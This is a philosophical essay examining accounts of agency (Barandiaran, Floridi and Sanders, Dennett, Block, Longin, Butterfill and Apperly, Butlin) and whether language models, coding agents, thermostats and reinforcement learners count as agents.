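Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer, as a workplace's does. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents also needed an observer to mark them out, the observer, who is also an agent, would need a second observer, and so on without end. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an organism's identity is its own, unlike an artefact's, which people give it.

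This resembles the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and the argument has a similar gap. The regress shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because people who define themselves could draw the boundary around a machine.

Interactional asymmetry is difficult to state precisely. An agent might seem to be whatever supplies the energy for a movement, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not help much either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way, and only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the asymmetry with three equations:

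dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations have the same form because the system and its environment influence each other. The third is asymmetric because the system's own state changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q, during some interval T. For example, the ground holds a diver up before she dives. Her muscles then change her relation to the ground, and from that moment gravity and air resistance govern her movement.

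The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions, since they come from a distinct individual who supplies the energy. They are not actions, because no norm applies to them. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, so the law of gravity, which a planet cannot violate, is not a norm. Meeting a norm is also not enough for agency. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where it needs to be, but the mother regulates it.

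A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions build its parts and the membrane around them, so its boundary does not depend on anyone's interests. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of how they affect those reactions. It moves towards what it needs by changing how it rotates its flagella, the threads that propel it.

Barandiaran and colleagues generalise from this case. They define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the network. The network also alters its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to sustain some of its processes. The definition does not mention life, and the processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or habits, which keep themselves going when people act on them. *Emergence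 and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of organisation from simple protocells to human autonomy.

### Whose norms?

Longin thought that AI systems easily meet the 2009 conditions, and this was part of his case that such accounts count too many things as agents. Whether AI systems do meet them easily depends on how we read the third condition. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) summarises it as requiring that the interaction be based on "certain normative parameters". A thermostat's set point fits that description. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) gives a stricter summary, in which the system must determine its own goals or norms.

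The stricter reading is right. When Barandiaran and colleagues discuss their examples, they ask whether the system generates the norm. They also conclude that a system should not serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside. Their example is optimising an externally fixed function, which is a fair description of training a network to reduce a loss.

A thermostat therefore does not count as an agent on this account. Other people assembled it and set its target temperature to 20 degrees. If it lets the house freeze, it fails by the householder's standard, but none of its own parts depends on the house being warm. It switches the boiler on and off but otherwise does little to change the conditions under which it operates.

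A robot vacuum cleaner is a better candidate, especially if it returns to its dock when its battery is low. It needs charge to move and has to move to the dock to recharge, so each process would stop without the other. Taken literally, the general definition may count the robot as an agent when it recharges, but not when it cleans the carpet, since a clean carpet doesn't help keep the robot running.

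Barandiaran and colleagues answer such a case by saying that a subsystem following a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the system. A rule that sends the robot home at 15 per cent charge looks like such a subsystem. But an animal's reflexes may also work independently of the rest of the animal, and Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of reflexes as an unsolved problem. The robot also differs from a bacterium in that it can sit in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and then resume work, whereas a bacterium whose metabolism breaks down soon falls apart. This difference is real, but it is less clear that it is a difference in agency.

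In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT and concluded that the models fail individuality and normativity, and partly fail interactional asymmetry. Engineers build and maintain a model, and nothing it writes keeps it in existence. It is also unclear whether the system is the network, the text passing through it or the hardware, which could run any other program just as well. The model's norms come from a loss function that people chose. It partly fails asymmetry because a chatbot does nothing until someone sends it a prompt.

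On that last point, Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a language model with stored notes, plans and tools can partly steer itself, because each piece of text it writes becomes part of its next input. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and manages his life with notes and photographs. A coding agent that chooses which file to open, for example, also chooses what it will have to respond to next. This moves it closer to being the source of its activity, but they think it still lacks norms of its own.

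One of their reasons for saying so is weak. They say that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never does so unprompted. However, a coding agent that reruns a test after each edit gets that prompt from its own activity and corrects the edit without anyone asking. Their better reason is that nothing is at risk for the model, which itself continues unchanged whether the test passes or fails.

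However, a norm that comes from outside an agent can still guide it. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this for social norms, provided that the individual adopts the norm and is affected in some way by success or failure in meeting it. If developers train a coding agent by rewarding edits that pass tests, failure during training affects the agent by changing its weights. A critic can reply that the neural network would have lasted just as long without the change. But this reply makes self-maintenance the test, and people often pursue goals that do nothing to maintain them. For example, a parent may die saving a child. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that the parent's goal is part of the habits and commitments that make up her identity, and that she acts to preserve that identity, but this is hard to accept when the act ends her life.

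The requirement that agents produce their own norms excludes current language models, but the case for applying it to every agent is incomplete. The requirement identifies organisms and systems organised like them. It is an open question whether goals set by designers could be enough for some other kind of agency.

### Floridi and Sanders on levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), make no demand that a system produce itself or its norms. They wanted to show that an artificial system can do good or evil without mental states, free will or responsibility. They propose three criteria for being an agent:

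- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features we choose to observe. Suppose we observe a coding agent only through the edits it makes over an afternoon. At this level it meets all three criteria, because it responds to test results, continues for dozens of steps after one instruction, and stops using a method that failed earlier. If we instead observe each run of the language model inside it, the model is neither autonomous nor adaptable, because every run needs an input and the same fixed weights process each one. The apparent change of method comes from a longer input, which now includes a note about the earlier failure.

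Neither description is false, and Floridi and Sanders would not ask which is the real one. This makes the criteria easy to apply, but they rule out very little. An ordinary thermostat only responds to the temperature. A more advanced one may also turn the heating on at six by its own clock and revise its timetable as it learns when people get up. It seems to meet all three criteria at the level of abstraction its owner is likely to use.

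van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), objects to an even broader definition in the same work. There, an agent is a system within an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on that environment. Floridi and Sanders accept that on this definition a person does not differ from an earthquake. van Lier replies that "agent" then adds nothing to "cause" or "force". The three criteria are stricter, since an earthquake does not obviously revise its own rules, but the learning thermostat suggests that her complaint still has some force.

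Van Lier mainly criticizes Floridi's later claim that ChatGPT and similar systems are agents without intelligence. Floridi argued that engineers had separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand or reflect. Van Lier's first objection is that a language model produces meaningful text only in collaboration with a user, who has to choose a suitable prompt and judge the result. Her second objection draws on Sven Nyholm's idea of a collaborative agent, in which a machine works under a person's supervision. If the agent that produces the text includes the user, it is not an agent without intelligence, because the user is intelligent.

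These objections work well when someone drafts a letter with a chatbot, but they are weaker when a coding agent takes fifty steps after one instruction, especially if the programmer doesn't know what is wrong with her code. She still gives the instruction and may check the result, but a manager does the same for an employee, and we don't conclude that the employee cannot act alone.

Van Lier prefers a narrower notion, taken from Helen Steward, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". Steward thinks that even simple animals settle things such as when to eat and which route to take to food. Van Lier combines this notion with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". An agent follows stable patterns that depend on its nature, history and surroundings, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify. They have stable patterns,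 and their choice of words includes some randomness, but a loaded die also combines a stable pattern with randomness and is not an agent. She more usefully suggests asking whether a model can decline to respond or settle anything without a prompt.

One can also keep the link between agency and intentionality but reduce intentionality to directedness, which requires neither a mind nor a purpose. Agency is then autonomous directedness, and plants, mobs and machines can all have it at one of three levels: active, reactive or proactive. This view develops Searle's distinction between a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, and an intention in action, which is part of the action. It treats the two as separate, so a system might be directed at something in what it does without having planned anything.

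Something can be directed in this sense without having content. A sunflower that turns towards the sun is directed at it, but this alone does not make the sunflower right or wrong about where the sun is. A falling rock has a direction too, so agents must differ from other things mainly in being "autonomous". Anyone who explains "autonomous" by saying that the system directs itself will face the same questions about boundaries and norms as Barandiaran and colleagues.

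### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett's intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour without a theory of how the system works inside. In "True Believers" (1981), he describes a predictor who treats the system as rational and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose. The predictor then expects the system to do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail has beliefs and desires in the full sense, so having them doesn't require particular internal states. Since Dennett thinks human content is derived too, he has no reason to require original content of a machine.

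The alternatives to the intentional stance are the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from what the system's designers built it to do. Neither is much use for predicting what a language model will do. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion arithmetical operations to write a 250-token summary of a 1,750-token essay. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation and worked 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years. With the intentional stance, a programmer can predict in a few seconds that a coding agent will open the date function after it reads an error message about 29 February.

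Dennett argues that the intentional stance picks out real patterns and is not just useful to people who can't do the physical calculations. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett says, they have missed a pattern that really exists. Similarly, a coding agent could have repaired the leap-year function with many different edits. Their common feature is that they make the test pass.

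The reply is convincing about patterns, but it does not show that whatever produces such a pattern is an agent, or explain how any particular action comes about. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* prefers a rival approach, agent determinism, because that approach is at least an attempt to explain how an action starts.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system's agency cannot be measured without a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They work in reinforcement learning and use a version of the 2009 conditions that separates normativity from adaptivity, and they argue that each condition requires such a choice.

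- **Boundary.** When a person uses a stick to feel her way, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. In a learning program, the agent might be the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. Calling some goals meaningful and others trivial takes a further principle.
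- **Adaptivity.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts as adapting. If only a change in the program's rule counts, it does not.

The point about goals has some mathematical support from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show what a system is pursuing, so researchers have to add an assumption, such as a preference for simple rewards.

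Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. They give a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they acknowledge that some principle, such as predictive power, might select the right frame. A quantity can also depend on a frame without being arbitrary. For example, it is a fact that a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and high relative to the track.

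Barandiaran and colleagues could also reply that a bacterium supplies its own frame, because the mutual dependence of its processes determines its boundary. This reply does not cover every case, since they admit that the modeller often chooses what counts as changing a condition rather than merely interacting. For a coding agent, the choice of boundary determines whether it has a memory and can follow a plan. It does if its notes are part of the agent, but if the agent is only the model, the notes belong to its environment and it remembers nothing between steps.

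### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) contains a well-known objection to judging minds by behaviour alone. Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that someone could type in an hour and store the list in a machine. The list is finite, because people type at a limited speed with a limited set of characters. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as the programmers could, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'.

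Block's example concerns intelligence, but it also bears on agency. A table could list, for every possible state of a software project and every instruction, the edit that a skilled programmer would make. A user could predict its edits by treating it as wanting the test to pass, yet nothing in it would track the fault, compare possible edits or keep to a plan. If this table would not be an agent, then being predictable from the intentional stance is not enough for agency, which also depends on what happens between input and output. Anyone who calls the table an agent would have to credit it with a goal, although it only finds an entry and copies it out.

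The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose that a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and that we want an entry for every string of just 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. There are 50,000 choices for each position, so the number of entries is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Most of these strings would be nonsense, but if only one in a trillion made sense, the table would still need about 10⁸² entries. For a file of 1,000 tokens, the full number is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

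This reply does not refute Block, who claimed that identical behaviour could in principle come from a system with no intelligence. A machine too big to build is enough to show that. The reply is more useful for judging what a real system's behaviour is evidence of. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so even if each weight could store a whole entry, the model would hold fewer than one in 10⁸² of the entries for 20-token strings. A language model that responds sensibly to sentences nobody has written before must therefore compute its answers rather than look them up, using internal states that serve for many different inputs.

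Good behaviour across a wide range of new cases is therefore evidence of internal structure, but it does not show what that structure is. A model might combine memorised fragments with some general rules, or it might keep track of the program it is editing. Either would be far smaller than Block's table, but only the second would contain anything that looked like a belief about the program.

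## Longin's middle ground between two accounts of agency

Block's lookup table suggests that an agent needs the right internal organisation as well as the right behaviour. Beliefs and desires of the kind Davidson described would provide that organisation, but requiring them excludes infants and most animals. Longin looked for a weaker requirement that only some machines could meet.

### The argument for a scale

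Longin calls the demanding account of agency the narrow notion and the minimal account the broad notion. His argument has five steps.

1. On the narrow notion, an agent must have intentional states that emerge from the system itself. No current AI system has them, so none is an agent.
2. On the broad notion, every AI system meets Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, so all of them are agents.
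3. AI systems seem to differ in their capacity to act. For example, the humanoid robot Sophia seems more of an agent than diagnostic software.
4. Neither notion can capture these differences, because each puts all AI systems in the same class.
5. Agency should therefore be a discrete scale, with the broad notion at the bottom, the narrow notion at the top and other sets of criteria in between.

A system either meets a given set of criteria or does not, and a more capable system meets stricter ones. Longin compares this approach with work on animals and groups, where the narrow notion of agency is also too strict and researchers have described separate kinds.

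The third step relies on people's impressions of systems, which can be misleading. Sophia seems more of an agent than a program that reads scans, perhaps because it has a face. Longin's robot vacuum cleaner is a better example. It can tidy a home but cannot use language or switch to new kinds of task. It is reasonable to want an account of agency that reflects such differences in ability.

The first two steps do not fit together well. Longin reports that on the broad notion a system must generate its own norms, and he says that AI systems trivially meet this condition because developers program them to reduce errors or maximise reward. But in the first step he denies that states supplied by developers can be the system's own. If a goal supplied by developers can belong to the system, it is unclear why a belief supplied by them cannot. If neither can, AI systems fail the broad notion too.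 The case for a middle ground would survive, since two notions that exclude every AI system also fail to distinguish one AI system from another, but the problem would then be that both notions are too strict.

Longin's middle account still includes intentionality. He writes that it "focuses on the possession of particular internal mental states". The proposal depends on what makes a state internal and which states he has in mind.

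### Internal and external intentionality

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, argued that computers could become moral agents if their own intentional states caused what they did. Longin takes the word "internal" from him. For Powers, external intentional states are those that people express outside the body, in speech, writing, maps and other artefacts. Even a shovel has external intentionality in this sense, because its designer relied on assumptions about the human hand, which were wrong if the handle does not fit. Internal intentional states stay in the mind. In a computer, they would emerge from the states of its hardware and software without being identical to them.

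Powers compares this distinction with Haugeland's distinction between original and derived intentionality, and sees no reason why the two should diverge. But they can, because the first concerns where a state is and the second concerns where its content comes from. For example, a beaver's warning slap is outside its body, like a speech act, but on Millikan's theory its meaning does not derive from any mind.

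Longin's version is closer to the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He calls intentionality internal if it emerges from the system itself, and external if observers attribute it to the system or developers script it. This puts both derived and as-if intentionality under "external", although Searle kept them apart.

Powers and Longin also disagree about whether machines can have internal intentional states. Powers thinks computers can in principle, but Longin thinks no current system can. Both hold that these states are not located in the hardware or the software. Powers says something similar about people, who have reasons for acting even though no arrangement of neurons is such a reason. So if an engineer inspects a program and finds nothing that looks like a belief, the computer may still have beliefs.

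Powers does less to show that a computer might have them. He asks what evidence could show that a computer's internal states are not meaningful to it, and can think of none. The same is true of a thermostat, and the lack of such evidence is no reason to think a computer's states are meaningful to it.

### A minimal theory of mind

Longin proposes a criterion from psychology for the middle of his scale. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask what a creature could represent that would let it keep track of others' beliefs without having the concept of belief. They compare this with avoiding poison. In their example, Sinéad knows nothing about toxins but treats foul-smelling food as dangerous. By representing smells, she keeps track of toxicity in a limited but useful range of cases. A creature might similarly keep track of beliefs by representing something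 else that is related to them.

Butterfill and Apperly build their answer by imagining a creature called Lucky, who at first represents only behaviour, and then adding one principle at a time.

1. Bodily movements form units directed to goals. An outcome is the goal of some movements if movements of that type brought it about in the past and these movements occur partly for that reason.
2. An agent can direct an action at an object only if it has encountered the object. To encounter something is to have it in one's field, which depends on distance, lighting, posture and whether anything blocks the view.
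3. An agent registers an object at a location if that is where it most recently encountered the object. The registration is correct if the object is still there, and the agent's action on the object will succeed only if the registration is correct.
4. An agent will act as if the object were where it registers it.

Each of these principles has exceptions. For example, a person may go to collect a parcel she has never seen. The principles only have to be right often enough to help Lucky predict what others will do.

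An experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) shows how the principles work together. An infant just over a year old watches a piece of melon go into one box while an adult is present. The melon moves to a second box while the adult is away. How long infants look at different outcomes suggests that they expect the adult to reach into the first box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants attribute a false belief to the adult.

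Butterfill and Apperly offer another explanation. The infant takes the adult's movements to have the goal of getting the melon. The adult has encountered the melon, so it can be the object of her action. She last encountered it at the first box, so she registers it there, but the melon has since moved, so her registration is incorrect. From this the infant can predict only that she will fail to get the melon. The fourth principle adds that she will act as if the melon were still in the first box, so the infant expects her to reach there.

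Chimpanzees may need only the third principle. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) let a low-ranking chimpanzee watch a dominant one see where food was hidden. If someone then moved the food without the dominant seeing, the low-ranking chimpanzee went for it more often than if the dominant had seen the move. The low-ranking chimpanzee only needed to expect the dominant to fail to find the food, and did not have to predict where it would look.

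An observer with only the theory's principles could not track a coding agent's mistake when it calls a library function that does not exist, because nobody can encounter something that has never existed. Butterfill and Apperly do not claim that infants or chimpanzees use these principles. They present a hypothesis that researchers could test, whereas Longin describes the theory as having already explained how children and primates track beliefs.

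He also says the theory has five principles but describes only four. The mistake goes back to Butterfill and Apperly, who mention "these five principles" but give only four and say that the fourth completes the construction. Spaulding (2013), in *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, refers to "5 (or perhaps 4)" principles and says she is not sure what the fifth is. Her candidates are optional extensions, such as a simple substitute for desire. The explanation of the melon experiment does not need a fifth principle.

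Spaulding's main objection is that the theory may be only a set of rules about behaviour, such as the rule that people look for things where they last left them. The principles mention only agents, objects, locations and the relations between them, so someone who thinks that infants merely follow behavioural rules could accept all of them. Butterfill and Apperly can reply that registration has some of the functions of belief, since it applies to all goal-directed actions, can be correct or incorrect, and influences what an agent does. This makes it more general than a rule about searching, but a sufficiently general rule about behaviour may be hard to distinguish from a very simple theory of mind.

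### Directed at something, but without content

Longin also wants the states in the middle of his scale to have a weaker kind of intentionality. He takes the idea from Hutto and Satne, who argue in *The natural origins of content* (2015) that philosophers should stop assuming that all intentionality involves content. On this view, a frog can be directed at flies, and evolution can explain why it responds to them and not to other things. But nothing in the frog represents flies, so nothing in it can be true or false of them.

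In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin call this basic directedness Ur-intentionality. They think that content arose from social practices, and they note that any such account risks circularity. A creature needs cognition to take part in social practices, and cognition involves intentionality. If intentionality always involved content, the creature would already need content to join the practices that are supposed to explain content. Ur-intentionality avoids this circularity because it has no content.

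Longin suggests that young children track other people's beliefs with this kind of intentionality. They interpret behaviour in terms of its goals, which only requires them to be directed at others and respond to them.

O'Brien and Opie (2015), in *Intentionality lite or analog content?*, object that this repeats the mistake of behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their history of stimuli and responses. What an animal senses at a given moment is too limited to explain such varied and specific behaviour, so the animal must have internal states that represent its surroundings. Evolutionary history may explain why trap-avoiding animals exist, but not how one of them avoids a trap today.

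O'Brien and Opie propose their own middle option. On an X-ray image, differences in brightness correspond to differences in bone density. The image has content because its structure resembles that of what it represents, but it does not express a proposition as a sentence does. O'Brien and Opie think most mental representation is like this. They admit that resemblance leaves some content unsettled. An X-ray of one twin's hand may resemble the other twin's hand just as closely, so something besides resemblance has to determine whose hand it shows. But the proposal does identify a kind of content that falls short of belief. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, makes the related complaint that Hutto and Satne also need to explain states that have content but are not beliefs or desires.

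Longin's two borrowings also conflict with each other. Hutto (2015) argues in *Basic social cognition without mindreading* that the minimal theory of mind still relies on representation. Lucky tracks relations, such as registering, that are not themselves representations, but she does so by representing them. Hutto prefers what he calls mind minding, in which a creature responds to what another is attending to without representing or attributing any mental state. If Longin adopted mind minding instead, his middle ground would at least be free of content. But the creature would then need only skill in responding to others, and it is hard to see which "particular internal mental states" he could still require.

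### Which machines would qualify

Longin concludes that few AI systems could meet his criterion. Rule-based programs fail it because developers write them for tasks set from outside, such as making recommendations, and learning systems fail it because they solve their tasks by extracting patterns from data. Either kind could qualify only if developers designed it specifically to attribute goals and to register its relation to objects.

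Programs with the belief-desire-intention architecture come closer to middle-level agency. They record the state of their surroundings, pursue goals and can cooperate with other agents. However, Longin says they cooperate by observing their environment, without attributing goals to anyone. He thinks a learning component could supply what is missing, and that such a hybrid could arguably count as a middle-level agent.

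These verdicts do not follow from the four principles. A developer could write all four into a rule-based program, which would then predict that an adult will reach into the first box. Someone outside the program set its task, but the principles don't cover where a system's goals come from. Longin's requirement of a special design is also doubtful for learning systems. Nobody designed the Othello network to track the board, but it learned to do so. Stories and conversations often depend on who saw what, so a model that learns to predict text could also learn some way to track this. Experiments would have to show whether any model has done so.

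### An agent with nobody to watch

The critics of the minimal theory of mind and of contentless intentionality all wrote before 2020, so they did not address Longin's conception of artificial agency. He faces further difficulties because he uses a theory of how creatures track minds to test whether something acts.

Butterfill and Apperly describe how one creature keeps track of what another has seen. A creature living alone has no use for this ability but may still act. Powers cites Herbert Simon's example of a self-driving vehicle that forms internal symbols for features of the landscape and uses them to steer. The vehicle has to keep track of the road, but when the road is empty, it has nobody else's beliefs to track. A coding agent repairing a date function is in a similar position.

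The ability is also not enough for agency. The infants in the melon experiment only watch. A camera system could use the four principles to predict where people will reach and only display its predictions.

Longin could reply that having a mind depends on understanding other minds. Davidson thought that a believer needs the concept of belief. Powers quotes Haugeland's similar view that nothing has original intentionality unless it can think about things like its own thoughts, the thoughts of others or the difference between truth and error. But Butterfill and Apperly built their theory for creatures that may have no concept of thought or truth, so fitting that theory would not meet Davidson's or Haugeland's requirements.

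Longin's restatement of the principles allows a better reply. In the original theory, Lucky represents what someone else has encountered and registered. In Longin's version, the agent itself must encounter an object before acting on it, must register it to succeed, and will act as if the object were where the agent last registered it. His version is inaccurate as a summary of the original theory, but it is a more sensible test of agency because it concerns how a system's own past guides what it does.

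A solitary agent can pass this revised test. Suppose a coding agent reads the date function, and a colleague then moves the leap-year check to another file. If the agent later edits the first file as if the check were still there, it has acted on a registration that is no longer correct. A robot vacuum that stores the position of its dock also passes, since it will drive to the old position after someone moves the dock. A simple thermostat fails because it responds only to the present temperature.

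The revised test therefore separates some machines from others, as Longin wanted. But belief-desire-intention programs also pass it, since they keep records and act on them even when the records are out of date. Longin excluded these programs because they do not attribute goals to others. He cannot keep excluding them on that ground if he wants a test that solitary agents can pass.

### Incorrect registrations and mental states

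A registration can be incorrect, which suggests that it has content. Butterfill and Apperly themselves compare it with belief in this respect. If registering requires content, it cannot be an example of the contentless intentionality that Longin wants.

In his defence, a registration is a relation, not a representation. Even after the melon has moved, it is still true that the adult last encountered it at the first box. Calling her registration incorrect may mean only that an action based on it will fail. A key likewise stops working when someone changes the lock, without having misrepresented the lock.

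This is right about the relation, but it leaves out how the relation affects what the adult does. A past encounter can influence her reach only if it has left some trace in her, and the trace makes her act as if the melon were in the first box. On theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's, the trace's function could be to carry information about where the melon is, in which case the trace has content and is now wrong. A follower of Hutto could say that the encounter merely left her disposed to reach in a certain direction. That might explain a single reach, but it is less convincing if the same trace also leads her to point at the first box when someone asks for the melon, and to guard that box when a rival comes near.

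Longin would do better to drop the claim that these states are contentless and instead require them to have content that need not be propositional. O'Brien and Opie's account of analog representation is one way to develop this idea.

It would also help with an apparent contradiction. Longin says that the minimal theory of mind explains behaviour "without presupposing mental states", but he requires agents in the middle of the scale to have particular mental states. The confusion seems to come from leaving out the words "as such". Longin reports that the theory does not require propositional attitudes or other representations at all, whereas Butterfill and Apperly say that a creature can use their theory without representing propositional attitudes, or any other representations, "as such". The creature can still have representations. Sinéad represents smells, though she does not represent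 toxins as such, and Lucky represents goals, encounters and registrations.

The most charitable reading, which makes Longin's position consistent, is that he uses "mental states" in two senses. His theory does not presuppose propositional attitudes such as full beliefs and desires, but it does require simpler, belief-like internal states.

It is less clear whether the middle level requires original content. If "internal" means what it meant in Longin's argument about the narrow notion, every current AI system fails the middle level too, because he thinks none of them has internal intentionality. A hybrid would also fail, unless combining rules with learning somehow produced internal intentionality. Machines like those he describes can qualify only if "internal" means just that the states are inside the system and help cause its behaviour, wherever their content came from. Longin never says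 that he is using the word in this weaker sense.

### A scale without a starting point

It is not obvious where agency begins on Longin's scale. He calls the broad notion the lowest possible level of agency, which implies that agency begins there. But he also thinks every AI system reaches that level, so we would learn almost nothing about a system from calling it an agent. He introduced the topic by suggesting that artificial agents might be moral agents and bear responsibility for what they do. Nobody would hold a thermostat responsible for a cold house, so responsibility must begin at some higher level, which we cannot identify from the scale alone.

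A defender can answer that agency need not have a single starting point. The law sets different ages for driving, voting and criminal responsibility without having to decide which one marks the real beginning of adulthood. Similarly, one level of agency might be enough for predicting a system's behaviour by its goals, while blaming it might require a higher one. IVADO (2026), a research consortium in Montreal, asks in a symposium programme whether adequate behaviour is sufficient for agency or whether we need access to a system's internal states. On a scale like Longin's, behaviour might settle whether a system reaches the bottom level, while higher levels would require evidence about its internal workings. This answer is good as long as someone explains why each purpose requires the level it does, which Longin does not attempt.

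The comparison with legal ages also assumes that the levels come in order, as ages do. Longin's own suggestions make this doubtful. Besides the minimal theory of mind, he mentions animal agency as another possible middle kind. It requires a physical body, some form of subjectivity, elementary intentional states that others can attribute to the animal, and the ability to initiate movement. He does not develop the idea but suspects it could apply to advanced artificial systems.

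Animal agency is in some ways a better test than the minimal theory of mind. A solitary animal can pass it, and a system that only watches will fail because the test requires initiating movement. But animal agency also requires subjectivity, which may bring back consciousness, the part of full intentionality that the minimal theory of mind leaves out. It also requires a body, which would exclude a coding agent however sophisticated its internal states were.

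The two middle kinds also can't be ranked on a single scale. A solitary animal might have animal agency without being able to track anyone's beliefs, while a program with no body might track beliefs very well. Symons and Abumusab's suggestion that agency has several dimensions fits these cases better, because it allows a system to have more of one kind of agency and less of another. Longin could accept this and keep his main idea that there are kinds of agency between the broad and narrow notions.

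## Representing outcomes and acting for reasons

A robot vacuum passes the revised version of Longin's test when it drives to where its dock used to be, because a record of its past guides it. The record explains where the robot goes, but not why it moves at all. An account of action also needs a desire-like state and some way for it to combine with the belief-like record. Reinforcement learning offers a candidate, because some learning programs represent the outcomes of their actions and how good those outcomes are. These representations need not be conscious or full propositional attitudes. Whether they must have original content is less clear, since the philosopher who has done most to develop the idea thinks agency has to come from learning.

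### Why an image classifier is not an agent

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies meets this condition, because learning put its behaviour under the control of a state that indicated monarchs. Butlin objects that an image classifier meets it too.

Butlin's example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It learned by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct answer after every attempt. If the picture shows a panda, the program adjusts the network's weights so that the label "panda" becomes more probable next time. Eventually some pattern of activation correlates with pictures of pandas, and training has connected the pattern to the label because of that correlation. On Dretske's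 theory, AlexNet therefore acts whenever it labels a panda. Butlin finds this hard to accept because the network pursues no goal. Its having a function does not make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and is not an agent.

DQN is a program that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It receives the pixels on the screen and the score, and it chooses among the moves open to a human player. Nobody tells it which move was correct. Its moves affect what appears on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture follows. A move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a part of the game with many points, so DQN has to learn which moves lead to points later as well as immediately.

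It does this by a method called Q-learning. For each action a in each state s, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking that action. After each move it computes an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes Q(s, a) by the error multiplied by a fraction called the learning rate.

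Suppose that opening a door in a game earns nothing, but the best action behind the door already has an estimated value of 10. If the estimated value of opening the door is 0 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimated value of opening the door rises to 1.8. Over many games, such updates raise the values of the moves that lead to the reward, and the program comes to open the door because of what lies behind it.

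Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Second, this process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to bring about a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

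These conditions exclude several systems that resemble agents:

- **Planners.** A route-finder whose programmer supplied the map can plan, but it has learned nothing.
- **Bandit solvers.** A program may learn which of several slot machines pays best, but its choices do not change the situation it faces next.
- **Mimics.** Someone could use supervised learning to train a network to copy DQN's moves. The copy might play equally well, but its training only rewarded it for matching DQN and took no account of what lay behind the door.

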